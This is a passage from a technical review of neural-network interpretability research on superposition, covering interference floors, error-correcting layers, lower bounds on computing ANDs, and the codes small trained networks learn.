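The diagonal contributes F to the sum on the right, so the other entries contribute at least F²/d − F = F(F − d)/d. Dividing this by the number of those entries, F(F − 1), gives the floor.

For three directions in a plane, the floor is (3 − 2)/(2 × 2) = 1/4, which corresponds to interference of size 1/2. The triangle arrangement, with directions 120 degrees apart, has exactly this interference between every pair, so no other arrangement or linear readout can have a lower average. The floor is much lower in large layers. With 4,096 dimensions and 16 times as many features, typical interference must be at least about 0.015. If 100 features are active and their contributions have random signs, the combined interference is about ten times larger, or 0.15.

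The floor applies to the readings, not to decisions based on them. Thresholding the readings can still correctly identify which features are present, as long as interference doesn't push any reading across the threshold. Borobia and colleagues emphasise this difference between recovering the strengths of features and identifying which ones are active.

### Why random codes reach the floor

Researchers have taken low interference as a sign that training found an efficient arrangement. Borobia and colleagues show that it is not, using a quantity called leverage. The leverage of feature i is

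hᵢ = fᵢᵀ S⁻¹ fᵢ, where S = f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ + …

The matrix S records how much the features together occupy each part of the space, and its inverse gives less weight to crowded parts. A feature at right angles to all others has a leverage of 1. The leverages of all F features add up to d, so their average is d/F. With the best linear readout for feature i, which has leverage hᵢ, the squared interference from all other features adds up to 1/hᵢ − 1. Since the leverages have a fixed sum, the total interference is smallest when they are all equal, which puts the code on the floor. The code's distance from the floor measures how unevenly the leverage is spread.

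Three features can be placed in two dimensions as a triangle, or with one feature on its own axis and the other two as an opposite pair. In the triangle, each feature has a leverage of 2/3, and the squared interference adds up to 3 × (3/2 − 1) = 1.5, the minimum. In the second arrangement, the leverages are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and the squared interference adds up to 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, or 1.33 times the minimum. After a ReLU, however, a single active feature can be read exactly from either arrangement.

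Random directions in many dimensions have nearly equal leverages without training. Borobia and colleagues generated seven random codes with between 4.5 and 85 times as many features as dimensions, and their interference was between 1.0000 and 1.0005 times the floor. A useless code can also reach the floor. If we assign two features to each of d orthogonal directions, all leverages are 1/2 and the interference is exactly at the floor, but no readout can distinguish two features that share a direction.

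They then measured 40 released matrices from several language models, with 576 to 4,096 dimensions. Twenty-four contain the feature directions of sparse autoencoders, and the other 16 are weight matrices through which a model's neurons write to its residual stream. All 40 measured 1.0055 to 1.2018 times the floor, higher than random codes of the same shape. Even the highest ratio means only about 10 percent more root-mean-square interference than the floor. The ratio varied more with the layer than with the size of the dictionary. For one layer of the model Pythia-160m, it stayed near 1.07 while the number of features rose from 5 to 85 times the number of dimensions.

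Borobia and colleagues also calculated how many features can be active before at least one becomes impossible to detect reliably with any weighted sum and threshold. The released matrices reached this limit with 4 to 40 fewer active features than random codes did. The limit is a worst case and does not describe typical inputs or most features.

The excess, and so the uneven leverage, seems to reflect what the language model learned rather than how sparse autoencoders train, although the evidence comes from a single pair of models. The research group EleutherAI released one set of dictionaries for the small language model SmolLM2-135M and another for a copy of it with random weights, and trained both sets of dictionaries with the same recipe. In all ten layers, the dictionaries from the random copy were closer to the floor, at 1.0038 to 1.0065. Directions that the autoencoder never uses also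 affect the measurement, and the matrices alone don't show which ones those are.

The ratio to the floor can't show whether a code is selective. Random codes reach the floor without any training, and in small networks that Borobia and colleagues trained, the ratio ranged from about 1 to 32 depending on the loss. Also, if unit-length directions reach the floor when each feature is read with its own direction, the squared readings sum to F/d for every unit-length activation. In the triangle, f₁ gives 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.5, and a direction at right angles to f₁ gives 0 + 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5. By this measure, an ideal code for linear reading gives features no advantage over other directions, so any selectivity has to come from what later layers do with the readings.

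### When interference helps

The discussion so far has treated interference as an error to remove. That makes sense for features that occur independently, but many real features occur together. Elhage and colleagues had already seen one effect of this in their toy model. When two features a and b always occurred together and dimensions were scarce, the network could store only their even mixture, (a + b)/√2, and lose the difference between them.

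In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied correlated features in real text. Their features are the 10,000 most frequent words in a set of Wikipedia articles, excluding common words such as prepositions. Each input records which of these words appear in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. A network of the same design as the 2022 toy model compresses this record and then reconstructs it.

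Interference can help when features occur together. Suppose two words always appear together and the network gives both the same direction, with a squared length of 1/2. When they appear, each word's reading is exactly 1, half from its own contribution and half from the other word's interference. The two squared lengths add up to 1, whereas two directions of length 1 would need 2. Prieto and colleagues generalise this to data whose variation fits into d dimensions. Reconstruction then needs a total squared length of only d, compared with about F if the directions have length 1 and a ReLU has to filter out the interference between them. A narrow layer or a training penalty on large weights therefore favours the solution that uses interference.

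The trained network used both methods. The direction for "Christmas" was close to the one for "December", so a mention of December raised the reading for Christmas. When a passage mentioned all twelve months, their contributions nearly canceled. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members depended even more on context. The network could hardly recover these words when they were presented alone, but it explained more than half of their variance in real passages. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81 percent of the test passages that contained it. When related words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false reading.

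In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words to a moderate standard, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear readout. In a smaller experiment with twelve features correlated in a circle, their directions also formed a circle when the layer had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, the network instead arranged the features in pairs with opposite directions and relied on the ReLU.

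Prieto and colleagues separate these cases from directions that represent a quantity. They trained a network to judge the relative position of two American cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. A linear readout recovered the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted to, with an R² of 0.98 (1 is perfect). As with place cells, a point halfway between two cities is another location.

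Responding to some mixtures can therefore help a network. When several words from the same subject are present, a partial match with a related word is evidence for that word, and removing the match would make the reconstruction worse. Suppression makes more sense when a mixture combines features that rarely occur together, such as a chess opening and a kidney disease. An experiment that averages over arbitrary pairs of features can obscure this difference, because a strong response to a mixture may reflect a learned correlation rather than a failure to correct errors.

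## Why computing with shared dimensions needs error correction, 2024 to 2025

Each layer of a deep network has to compute new features from the old ones and pass them on, along with their errors, in fewer dimensions than there are features. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* how a network could do this for Boolean features, which are either absent (0) or present (1), when at most k of the F features are present at once.

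### Computing every pair at once

The AND of two Boolean features is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can compute it as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Hänni and colleagues consider a layer that computes the ANDs of all pairs, a task they call the universal AND. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so using one neuron per pair would require a very large layer.

Their construction needs far fewer neurons because few features are present at a time. Suppose first that each feature has its own input line. Each neuron connects to each feature with a small probability q. All connections have weight 1, and each neuron has a bias of −1. A neuron's activity is therefore the number of present features it connects to, minus one, or 0 if there are none. To read the AND of features a and b, we average the activities of all neurons connected to both.

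For example, take 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons and q = 0.05. Each neuron then reads about 50 features, and each pair has about 25 neurons in common. If three features are present, the readings for a and b are on average:

| Features present | Average reading | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and one other | 1.05 | 1 |
| a and two others | 0.10 | 0 |
| three others | 0.007 | 0 |

A threshold of 1/2 gives the right answer for nearly all pairs, so 10,000 neurons can replace 499,500. Most of the error comes from neurons whose selection happens to include a third present feature.

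For large F, Hänni and colleagues set q to (log F)²/√d. Each pair then has about (log F)⁴ neurons in common, and for a fixed k the error is at most about (log F)⁴/√d. Keeping the error below ε takes on the order of (log F)⁸/ε² neurons. This number grows much more slowly than the number of pairs, but it can still be larger. Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ F)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features. At ε = 0.2, and ignoring constant factors, the theorem's guarantee then requires about 620 billion neurons, more than the 500 billion pairs. The construction can work with fewer neurons, as the small example shows, but exact constants for random codes were not available until 2026.

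A layer with random Gaussian weights also makes all the ANDs readable. The readout for a pair adds the activities of neurons that both features affect with the same sign, and subtracts the others. Reading an AND from a layer therefore doesn't show that the network uses it. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies a small network trained on the universal AND, and *The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that the solutions such networks learn need not use the mechanism of the theoretical constructions.

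### How errors grow from layer to layer

If the inputs are in superposition, the readings x₁ and x₂ include interference. Suppose both are too high by e. If both features are present, the neuron outputs (1 + e) + (1 + e) − 1 = 1 + 2e. If only one is present, it outputs (1 + e) + e − 1 = 2e. In both cases, the output error is twice the error in each reading.

Writing the results back into shared dimensions adds new interference. If this interference is 0.03 per layer and the first readings are also wrong by 0.03, the error can reach 0.09, 0.21, 0.45 and 0.93 over the next four layers. At 0.93, a reading no longer shows whether a feature is present. This is a worst case, since errors with opposite signs partly cancel. For layers with random weights, Hänni and colleagues derive an error bound that grows by a factor of about √k per layer, where k is the number of features present, so with nine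 features it roughly triples.

Errors that grow across layers are easy to overlook. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, studied how to pack many small circuits into one large network. They found that an earlier sketch of the idea was wrong about how errors spread, and that its errors blow up over several layers. In their revised design, the main error arises when signal from active circuits leaks into inactive ones and returns to the active circuits as noise one layer later. They therefore warn experimenters that the biggest errors don't appear until the second layer.

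Raising the threshold solves only half of the problem. The function 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) returns exactly 0 when one feature is present and e is below 0.25, but when both are present it returns 1 + 4e. To remove errors in both cases, the network needs a function that is flat around 0 and also flat around 1. Two ReLUs are enough:

round(x) = 3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3)

This function returns 0 for readings up to 1/3 and 1 for readings of 2/3 or more, so it turns 0.2 into 0 and 0.85 into 1. It rises steeply in between, so if a feature is absent but its reading is 0.6, the function returns 0.8 and makes the error worse.

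Rounding works only if there is a gap between the readings for present and absent features. Hänni and colleagues illustrate this with points in a square centred on zero. One feature is present when the first coordinate is positive, and another when the second coordinate is positive. A straight line can separate the points with each feature from those without it, but no single layer can make the AND of the two features linearly separable. Points with both features can be arbitrarily close to points missing one, and a layer can stretch distances only by a limited factor. The theory therefore assumes that every reading is within a small ε of 0 or 1, which excludes features whose strength varies continuously.

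### The error-correction layer

Rounding every feature separately would take two neurons per feature, which defeats the purpose of superposition. The correction layer of Hänni and colleagues rounds neurons instead of features. It uses a new random code that assigns each feature about √(d/k) neurons, with a random sign, +1 or −1, at each.

The layer receives an activation from which every feature can be read with an error of at most ε. It reads all F features and adds each reading, with the appropriate signs, to the neurons in that feature's new set. Both operations are linear, so a single d × d matrix can perform them, and the network doesn't need F neurons to hold the readings.

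Without errors, each neuron would now contain the sum of the signs of the present features that use it, a whole number that is usually 0 and sometimes 1 or −1. Errors in the readings shift this number slightly. The layer then applies a staircase function, built from eight ReLUs, that rounds each neuron's value to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. If the shift is less than 1/3, this recovers the correct number exactly. The result is the new code for the present features, except at the rare neurons where three or more of them add up to a number outside this range.

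Suppose there are a million dimensions and four million features, four of which are present. Each feature uses 500 neurons, and each neuron is shared by 2,000 features. If the features' directions are random, the error in reading a feature is typically about 0.002. At each neuron, 2,000 such errors with random signs add up to about 0.09, so only about one neuron in 5,000 shifts by more than 1/3. Each feature can later be read by averaging its 500 neurons, so a few wrong ones have little effect.

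The new directions overlap too, so linear readings of the corrected activation still have errors of about √(k/d). The rank-trace floor makes errors of about 1/√d unavoidable when features far outnumber dimensions. Correction removes the error that computation adds, so the next layer starts with the same low level of error as the previous one.

Apart from logarithmic factors, the layer tolerates reading errors up to about

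ε = d^(1/4) / (F^(1/2) k^(1/4))

With more features, each neuron adds up more readings, so each reading has to be more accurate. If k is small and fixed, the tolerance for d = 10,000 dimensions is about 0.1 with 10,000 features, but only 0.01, or 1/√d, with a million features, or d^1.5. Linear readings have interference of at least 1/√d, so the design cannot handle more than d^1.5 features.

Hänni and colleagues then alternate layers that compute ANDs with layers that correct errors. The resulting network imitates a Boolean circuit, a sequence of stages that each compute F values, each from at most two values of the previous stage. If at most k values are 1 at every stage, about F^(2/3)k² neurons per layer and two layers per stage are enough. For fixed k, a network with d neurons per layer can therefore imitate a circuit about d^1.5 wide. Because each correction layer resets the error, the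 number of stages can grow as any fixed power of F.

The guarantee excludes a fraction of inputs that becomes negligible for large F. It therefore provides what *The Ball and the Box* calls reliability, but not robustness against inputs chosen to exploit the code. The proof is also less complete than the main text suggests. Shi and colleagues call it a proof sketch with draft supporting material, and parts of the appendix are unfinished.

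### Three neuron counts for the AND task

The abstract of *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* gives F^(2/3) neurons for the universal AND with inputs in superposition. Shi and colleagues list √F/ε², the count in the paper's theorem. The difference depends on what happens to the results. The table assumes a fixed k and omits logarithmic factors.

| Inputs | Use of the ANDs | Neurons |
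|---|---|---|
| Each feature on its own line | Read once | 1/ε² |
| In superposition | Read once | √F/ε² |
| In superposition | About F of them feed further layers | F^(2/3) |

The F^(2/3) in the last row is the d^1.5 result solved for d. The random-selection design also seems to need that many dimensions for a single layer. The short proof of the √F theorem keeps the random selections and replaces the exact inputs with noisy readings. Each neuron then adds up about F/√d readings, each with an error of about 1/√d. If the errors have random signs, they total about √F/d^(3/4), which stays small only if d is larger than F^(2/3).

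The layer with random weights can nevertheless read the ANDs once with √F neurons, because each neuron receives contributions only from the few features that are present, instead of adding up thousands of separate readings. Hänni and colleagues state that d such neurons are enough for any number of features that grows as a fixed power of d, with an error of about 1/√d. This includes F = d², so the count that Shi and colleagues list is correct for reading the ANDs once, while the count in the abstract applies to a network that goes on computing.

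### Whether every network needs correction

Hänni and colleagues showed in 2024 that errors could grow exponentially in their own network design and that correction layers prevent this. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim cite them for the claim that a network must implement error correction to compute in superposition, but the 2024 paper does not prove that every such network needs it.

Some of the constructions by Hänni and colleagues do not use an error correction step. A single layer can compute all the ANDs, and a circuit with several stages can also be compressed into one layer, although the width of that layer grows exponentially with the number of stages. A network could also avoid creating errors. *Block structured computation in superposition* describes a zero-error design and reports a test in which a layer of 1,280 neurons ran 16,384 randomly initialised circuits of width 8. The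 test covered only one layer, but the output has the same format as the input, so further layers could follow.

The arithmetic supports only the weaker claim that, if each layer enlarges the errors it receives, a deep network has to avoid errors or include a step that shrinks them. How quickly errors grow in a trained network, and whether it has enough layers for that growth to matter, are empirical questions.

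### What correction implies for selectivity

A calculation with the correction layer's rounding rule shows that the layer is selective. Pushing the activation along the direction of an absent feature raises that feature's reading by the length of the push and shifts each neuron in the feature's set by the same amount. Ignoring background noise, the layer keeps these neurons at their old values until the push reaches a length of 1/3. At 2/3, it treats the feature as fully present.

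An even mixture of two absent features at right angles raises each feature's reading by only 0.71 times the mixture's length, so the layer responds only once that length reaches 0.47. For an even mixture of ten such features, the length must reach 1.05. In the example with four million features, a change in a random direction must have a length of about 7.5 to shift a typical neuron by 1/3. The layer is therefore selective in the local and normalised senses. It is also nearly selective in the global sense, because the design gives all features about equally large sets of neurons.

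Mathematically, a network can respond to single features and ignore their mixtures even when the features share dimensions, provided that the features are Boolean, few are present at once, and the total number of features stays below about d^1.5. However, the layer also ignores a feature present at strength 0.3.

The construction does not show that trained networks behave this way or that computing in superposition requires selectivity. The layer with random weights computes all the ANDs, but it has no flat range and no preference for features. It responds about equally strongly to small pushes of the same length in every direction. A flat range in a trained network would fit with error correction but would not prove it. Hänni and colleagues therefore call earlier findings of activation plateaus in the language model GPT-2 small only weak evidence for such a mechanism.

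### Lower bounds on computation

The d^1.5 limit applies to one design, but Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, asked what limits apply to any design. In their main task, the network must output the AND of each pair in an ordered list of F pairs of input features, in the order listed. The same architecture must handle every possible list, with only its parameters changing.

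Different lists require different behaviour, so they need different parameters. A set of F pairs can be ordered in F! ways (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to F), so for almost all of these orders the parameters must contain about log₂(F!) bits, which is roughly F log₂ F. For a million ANDs, log₂(F!) is 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per parameter, a network with a single square weight matrix needs at least 1,520 neurons.

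In general, computing F features takes at least on the order of √(F log F) neurons, so d neurons can compute at most on the order of d²/log d features. The number of features they can store without computing on them can grow exponentially with d. Computation is more limited because the network's parameters must hold the information about which features combine.

Converting the bound from bits to neurons assumes a constant number of square layers and a constant number of bits per parameter. The bound also applies to the whole family of tasks, so a particular function may need much less. The universal AND produces F(F − 1)/2 results from few neurons, which doesn't contradict the bound because the universal AND is one fixed function. The readout selects the pair, and the neuron count doesn't include the readout.

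The bound on the parameters also depends on whether the outputs must be in a particular order. If any order is acceptable and the list contains at most half of all possible pairs, the bound for networks that may make some errors falls to about F bits, up to a constant factor. Adler and Shavit handle errors by treating the functions as codewords, with one symbol for each input. Functions that differ on enough inputs remain distinguishable even if the network gets almost half of the inputs wrong. Shi and colleagues add that this fraction refers only to inputs that activate one of the chosen pairs. If the list contains only a few of the possible pairs, a network that always outputs zeros would be right on most other inputs with two active features.

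The lower bound doesn't depend on the feature directions or the activation function, so it doesn't show that a network needs error correction or selectivity.

Adler and Shavit also give a construction with about √F log F neurons, close to their lower bound. It encodes each input feature as a random set of neurons and recovers it by averaging over that set. Each AND has its own random set of neurons, called an output channel, and the network sends both of the AND's inputs there. Further ReLU steps turn values near 0 into exactly 0 and values near 1 into exactly 1. Because the results are exact, the network can repeat the computation any number of times without accumulating errors. The construction corrects errors as part of each computation instead of in a separate layer. For large d, it handles more than d^1.5 features.

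Output channels work well for inputs that contribute to few ANDs. An input that contributes to more than F^(1/4) of them would activate too many channels, so the construction handles those inputs separately. The main proof allows only two features to be present at once. With k present, the number of neurons rises by a factor of about k·2^k times a logarithm, and for k = 10, k·2^k alone is more than 10,000. Some form of sparsity is probably unavoidable. Adler and Shavit note that if a single layer with even slight superposition could compute the ANDs without sparsity, the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a widely used assumption about the running time of algorithms, would be false.

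### Codes that can be read from the weights

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) proposed that trained networks use similar channels, an idea they call feature channel coding. In this account, the code of a computed feature is a set of neurons that each perform the same small computation. All the inputs needed for that feature have weights of the same kind at those neurons.

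In one example, a network computes x₃ AND x₆ with neurons 4 and 10, each of which calculates ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1). Suppose x₂ AND x₄ also uses neuron 10, along with neuron 12. If only x₂ and x₃ are present, neuron 10 fires although neither AND is true, but neurons 4 and 12 stay inactive. Only half of the neurons for each AND are active, so a later layer can reject both ANDs with a threshold above one half. If each AND uses more neurons, an accidental overlap makes up a smaller share of them.

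If a network works this way, researchers can find the codes without running it by looking for inputs that have positive weights at the same neurons, mostly ignoring the exact sizes of the weights. Adler and colleagues did this for small networks that had learned Boolean formulas or a one-dimensional version of a vision task. In some of these networks, they recovered all the codes and the computation from the weights alone. The shared patterns appeared much more often than chance would predict, and they formed gradually during training. When the formulas needed more codes than the networks could fit, the networks no longer computed them accurately.

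Most of this evidence comes from networks with one hidden layer that receive each feature on its own input line. For deeper networks, Adler and colleagues propose splitting each weight matrix into a part that decodes the old features and a part that writes the new codes, but their results are preliminary. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, describes an obstacle. If two successive layers both hold features in superposition, many weights between individual features are interference weights, which reflect overlaps between directions rather than useful connections. Two features could then have matching weights at the same neurons without the network combining them.

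## The codes that small networks use, 2025 to 2026

Researchers designed the 2024 constructions by hand. To find out whether training produces similar codes, they need a task that makes a network compute more functions than it has neurons, but is small enough that they can analyze the trained network. The first popular task for this had a loophole.

### A gain from mixed targets

In 2025 Braun and colleagues introduced a toy model of what they called compressed computation. Its input has 100 features, each of which is usually 0 and otherwise a random value between −1 and 1. The network has only 50 ReLU neurons and must return x + ReLU(x) for each feature x. A residual connection carries the input directly to the output, so the neurons seem to have only the 100 ReLU(x) terms left to compute.

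Without superposition, the network could compute 50 of the ReLUs exactly and ignore the rest. An ignored feature is positive half the time it is active, and the mean square of a positive value is 1/3, so its mean squared error when active is 1/6. Averaged over all 100 features, this naive solution has a loss of 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all features alike, which looked like computation in superposition.

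Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to something else. The model places its features along fixed random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions and reads them back along the same directions. These directions overlap by about 0.03, so the residual connection delivers each feature with small amounts of the others mixed in, and the neurons have to compensate. This is equivalent to training the 50 neurons alone on

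target for feature i = ReLU(xᵢ) + Mᵢ₁x₁ + Mᵢ₂x₂ + …

where Mᵢⱼ is minus the overlap between directions i and j, and Mᵢᵢ is 0.

The extra terms make the task easier. Suppose there are two features and one neuron, and only one feature is active at a time, with a value of 1 or −1. This gives four possible inputs. If the targets are clean, a neuron devoted to feature 1 makes an error of 1 on one of the four inputs, so the average squared error is 0.25. A shared neuron that adds both features and sends half its activity to each output makes two errors of 0.5 on each of two inputs, which also averages 0.25.

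Adding a third of each feature to the other's target lowers the average squared error to 0.17. When a feature has the value 1, the targets are 1 and 1/3, and the shared neuron can send 2/3 to both outputs. When it has the value −1, the targets are 0 and −1/3, and the neuron outputs 0. The error falls because mixing makes the two targets more alike, although the neuron separates the features no better than before.

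A rough version of this calculation for the full model assumes that the neurons reproduce the 50 strongest directions in the targets for positive inputs and stay inactive for negative ones. It gives a loss of about 0.064, and the gain is largest when the entries of M have a typical size of about 0.03. Both numbers are close to the experimental results. When Bhagat and colleagues increased the size of a random M, the loss fell until about 0.03 and then rose again. The trained neurons also read and wrote mostly within the 50 strongest directions.

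With M set to zero, the network did not beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. Mixing might still have been necessary only for finding a good solution during training. But when a network trained with mixing was trained further on clean targets, its loss immediately returned to the naive level.

The "probably" in their title is fair. They also built weights from M alone, without training, and these beat the naive loss but not the trained network, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained. The 0.083 figure applies to clean targets, and they did not recalculate it for mixed ones, so the size of the original advantage is uncertain. This doesn't affect the tests with clean targets.

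### Why a fourth-power loss favours sharing

Removing the residual connection makes the targets clean, but under the usual squared (L2) loss, the network then computes only half of the features and ignores the rest. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, at Lucius Bushnaq's suggestion, replaced L2 with the L4 loss, the mean fourth power of the errors.

One error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 have the same sum of squares, but their fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.01 respectively. Training with L4 therefore favors many small errors over one large one. In the example with two features, one neuron and clean targets, the devoted neuron and the shared neuron both have a loss of 0.25 under L2. Under L4, the devoted neuron's loss is still 0.25, but the shared neuron's falls to 0.0625.

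The trained networks show the same change. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim calculated each feature's mean squared error and divided the standard deviation of these 100 numbers by their mean. This ratio is 0 if all features have the same error, and 1 if half have no error and the other half have equal errors. It was 0.999 under L2, and between 0.028 and 0.046 for every higher exponent they tried, from 2.5 to 8. The change therefore doesn't depend on choosing 4 over another exponent above 2.

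This exponent applies to errors during training and is different from the exponent p of the response model, so a network trained with L4 need not have a p of 4.

### Sparse codewords and their decoder

In the L4 network, each feature has a weight of about 0.34 to each of the five to seven neurons in its codeword, and about −0.02 to all others. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. In the Boolean networks of Adler and colleagues, the inputs that a formula combines share a set of neurons, whereas each codeword in the L4 network belongs to a single feature.

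Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the choice of neurons identifies a feature. They took the activity that one feature produced in its codeword and placed it on another feature's codeword, which had the same number of neurons. In every case, the network's largest output was the one for the second feature.

The output weights nearly match a scaled version of the input weights' pseudoinverse, the linear map that comes closest to undoing them (cosine 0.996). The network returns only about 0.81 times the correct value for an active feature, an error of about 0.19 on a feature with strength 1. The same scaling shrinks the leakage into inactive features, which cuts the L4 loss from that leakage by more than half (0.81⁴ ≈ 0.43).

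Given the codewords, three numbers describe most of the network: the weight inside a codeword, the weight outside it and the decoder's scale. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried this description with codes they made themselves.

| Network | L4 loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 1.00 |
| Trained codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Designed code, equal sharing, small overlaps | 1.12 |
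| Random code, small overlaps | 1.36 |
| Designed code, equal sharing, overlaps not reduced | 1.67 |
| Random code, overlaps not reduced | 1.90 |
| Half of the features exact, the rest ignored | about 28 |

The designed codes in the table use five neurons per feature. "Equal sharing" means every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords. The best designed code does as well as the trained codewords under the same description, so training doesn't seem to have found a special arrangement. Any sparse code with small, even overlaps works nearly as well.

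The last 12 percent is less clear. Neurons that belong to more codewords have lower weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation in weights within a codeword. But when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted individual weights to a code with perfectly equal sharing, the weights varied almost as much.

This network does little error correction, although a sparse code would make it possible. Its neurons have no bias, so doubling the input doubles the output, and the network responds to a lone feature at any strength. When one feature is active at strength 1, the neurons outside its codeword are at about −0.02, and a second feature can activate them once its strength exceeds about 0.06. The network is also barely selective. Based on the average weights, an even mixture of two features with separate codewords should give each feature about 0.67 times the output it would get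 alone. The squares of these two outputs add up to 0.89, compared with 1 for a pure feature.

### How many features a linear readout can separate

Borobia and colleagues trained such networks with 50 to 400 neurons and twice as many features, using one loss or the other. The table gives each code's ratio to the rank-trace floor and the limit on how many features can be active if a weighted sum and a threshold are to detect the worst feature. A limit of 8.04 allows up to eight active features.

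| Neurons | Ratio to floor, L2 | Ratio to floor, L4 | Ratio to floor, random code | Limit, L2 | Limit, L4 | Limit, random code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.6 | 1.0006 | 1.0187 | 1.00 | 4.49 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 1.0003 | 1.0099 | 1.00 | 6.02 | 4.43 |
| 200 | 29.9 | 1.0002 | 1.0049 | 1.01 | 8.04 | 6.24 |
| 400 | 32.3 | 1.0001 | 1.0025 | 1.07 | 10.51 | 8.91 |

The L2 networks fail because their feature directions have very different lengths. A feature that the network mostly ignores has a short direction, which combinations of other features can easily match. Because even random codes lie close to the floor, the limits are a better measure of the L4 networks. L4 training raises the limit by one to two active features over a random code.

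The gain comes from the code, not the readout. When Borobia and colleagues froze a random code and trained only the output weights, the limit stayed slightly below that of an untrained code. In networks of 200 neurons, the limit fell from 8.04 with twice as many features as neurons to 5.62 with four times as many.

The advantage over random codes may not last in larger networks. It fell from 42 percent with 50 neurons to 18 percent with 400. However, all sizes had the same number of training steps, so the largest networks may have needed more training. The limits apply to features that are fully present or absent, while the networks trained on features of varying strength.

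### Dense circuits for pairwise AND

Training can also produce a dense code. In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained a network on the universal AND, which is the AND of every pair of features, using 100 Boolean features, of which three were usually active. Each feature had its own input, and a trained linear readout returned the AND of each pair. Every neuron in the trained network was connected to every feature, whereas the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues connects each neuron to a small share of them. Each neuron in the trained network used only two weights, typically 0.1 for three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest.

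For any pair a and b, this divides the neurons into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active features, their activities are:

| a | b | Both weights positive | Only a's positive | Only b's positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we add the first and last groups, subtract the two middle ones and multiply the result by 4, we get 1 in the bottom row and 0 in the others, which is the AND. A third active feature disturbs every neuron, but its weights are random, so averaging over many neurons removes most of the disturbance.

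Using several approximations, Newgas estimates that the variance of the dense circuit's error is about k²/d for k active features and d neurons, leaving out constant factors. For the sparse construction, it is about k/(√d (log F)²), where F is the number of features. The dense circuit is therefore more accurate when few features are active, because each result averages over all the neurons instead of a small group. When ten or more of the 100 features were active, the network began to shift to cruder solutions, such as returning 0.4 times the sum of the two features.

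Even a first layer with frozen random weights led to a similar readout, and the two-valued weights reduced the loss only by a constant factor. Training on this task therefore does little to favor one code over another. It also does nothing to make the network clean up its results, since no further layer computes with them. The choice between a sparse and a dense code also matters for interpretability, because in a dense circuit no small group of neurons is dedicated to a particular AND.

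### Codes that discard strength

The task in Gibson (2026), *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, comes closer to error correction. The input is a sum of several tokens with different positive strengths, drawn from a vocabulary much larger than the network's width. The network must assign equal probability to these tokens and zero to all others, so it has to discard the strengths and recover only which tokens are present.

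A Bloom filter stores a set by marking a few fixed positions for each item. An item is treated as present if all of its positions are marked. Stored items always pass this test, but an absent item sometimes passes too because other items have marked all of its positions. In Gibson's trained network, each token has a sparse set of neurons that serve as its positions.

If each token uses 5 of 50 neurons, for example, and two tokens together mark 10, there is about a 1 in 8,400 chance that all 5 neurons of another random token are marked. In rare cases, the trained network made this kind of error, giving an absent token whose neurons were all marked about the same probability as the real ones. Overlap between features that are active together makes such errors less likely, because they then mark fewer neurons in total.

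The marked positions have widely varying values before the hidden layer and lie in a narrow range after it. Gibson's hand-made construction achieves this with neurons that subtract whatever exceeds a fixed cap, so with a cap of 0.3, values of 0.4 and 1.7 both become 0.3. This removes errors in the strength of features that are present, but a spurious value of 0.1 stays at 0.1 because the output is not also flat around zero.

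A network of this kind cleans up its activations but isn't selective for pure directions. An even mixture of two tokens contains each at strength 0.707, which is above the cap, so the network treats both as present, which is correct for its task. Gibson's explanation of the trained network is incomplete. In particular, it doesn't account for how evenly the network divides the probability.

### A network trained to remove noise

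In January 2026 Dmitry Vaintrob, who co-wrote *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, described a network that he and Lucas Teixeira had trained to correct errors in its input. Each input is a list of zeros with two or three ones, with a little random noise added to every entry. The network must return the list without the noise. If each feature had its own neuron, rounding each entry would be enough, but everything has to pass through a single hidden layer with fewer neurons than features. In the main example, 3,072 features share 1,024 neurons.

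Such a network would learn to output all zeros if it were trained with a plain squared loss. If two of 3,072 entries are 1, that output has a mean squared error of only 0.00065. Vaintrob therefore rebalanced the loss so that ignoring the active features no longer gave a low loss.

The neurons have no biases, and their activation function is tanh(x)³. It is almost flat around zero, where an input of 0.2 gives 0.008, and it levels off at 1 and −1 for large inputs. Vaintrob chose it partly because it simplifies the theory, but it also gives each neuron the two flat ranges that rounding needs. Suppose a neuron reads only one feature, with a weight of 1.5. Starting from an empty input, a push of length 0.2 along that feature produces a response of 0.025. A push of the same length along an even mixture of that feature and another produces 0.009, which is 37 percent of the single-feature response.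 For a linear neuron, it would be 71 percent. The activation function therefore provides some selectivity before any training.

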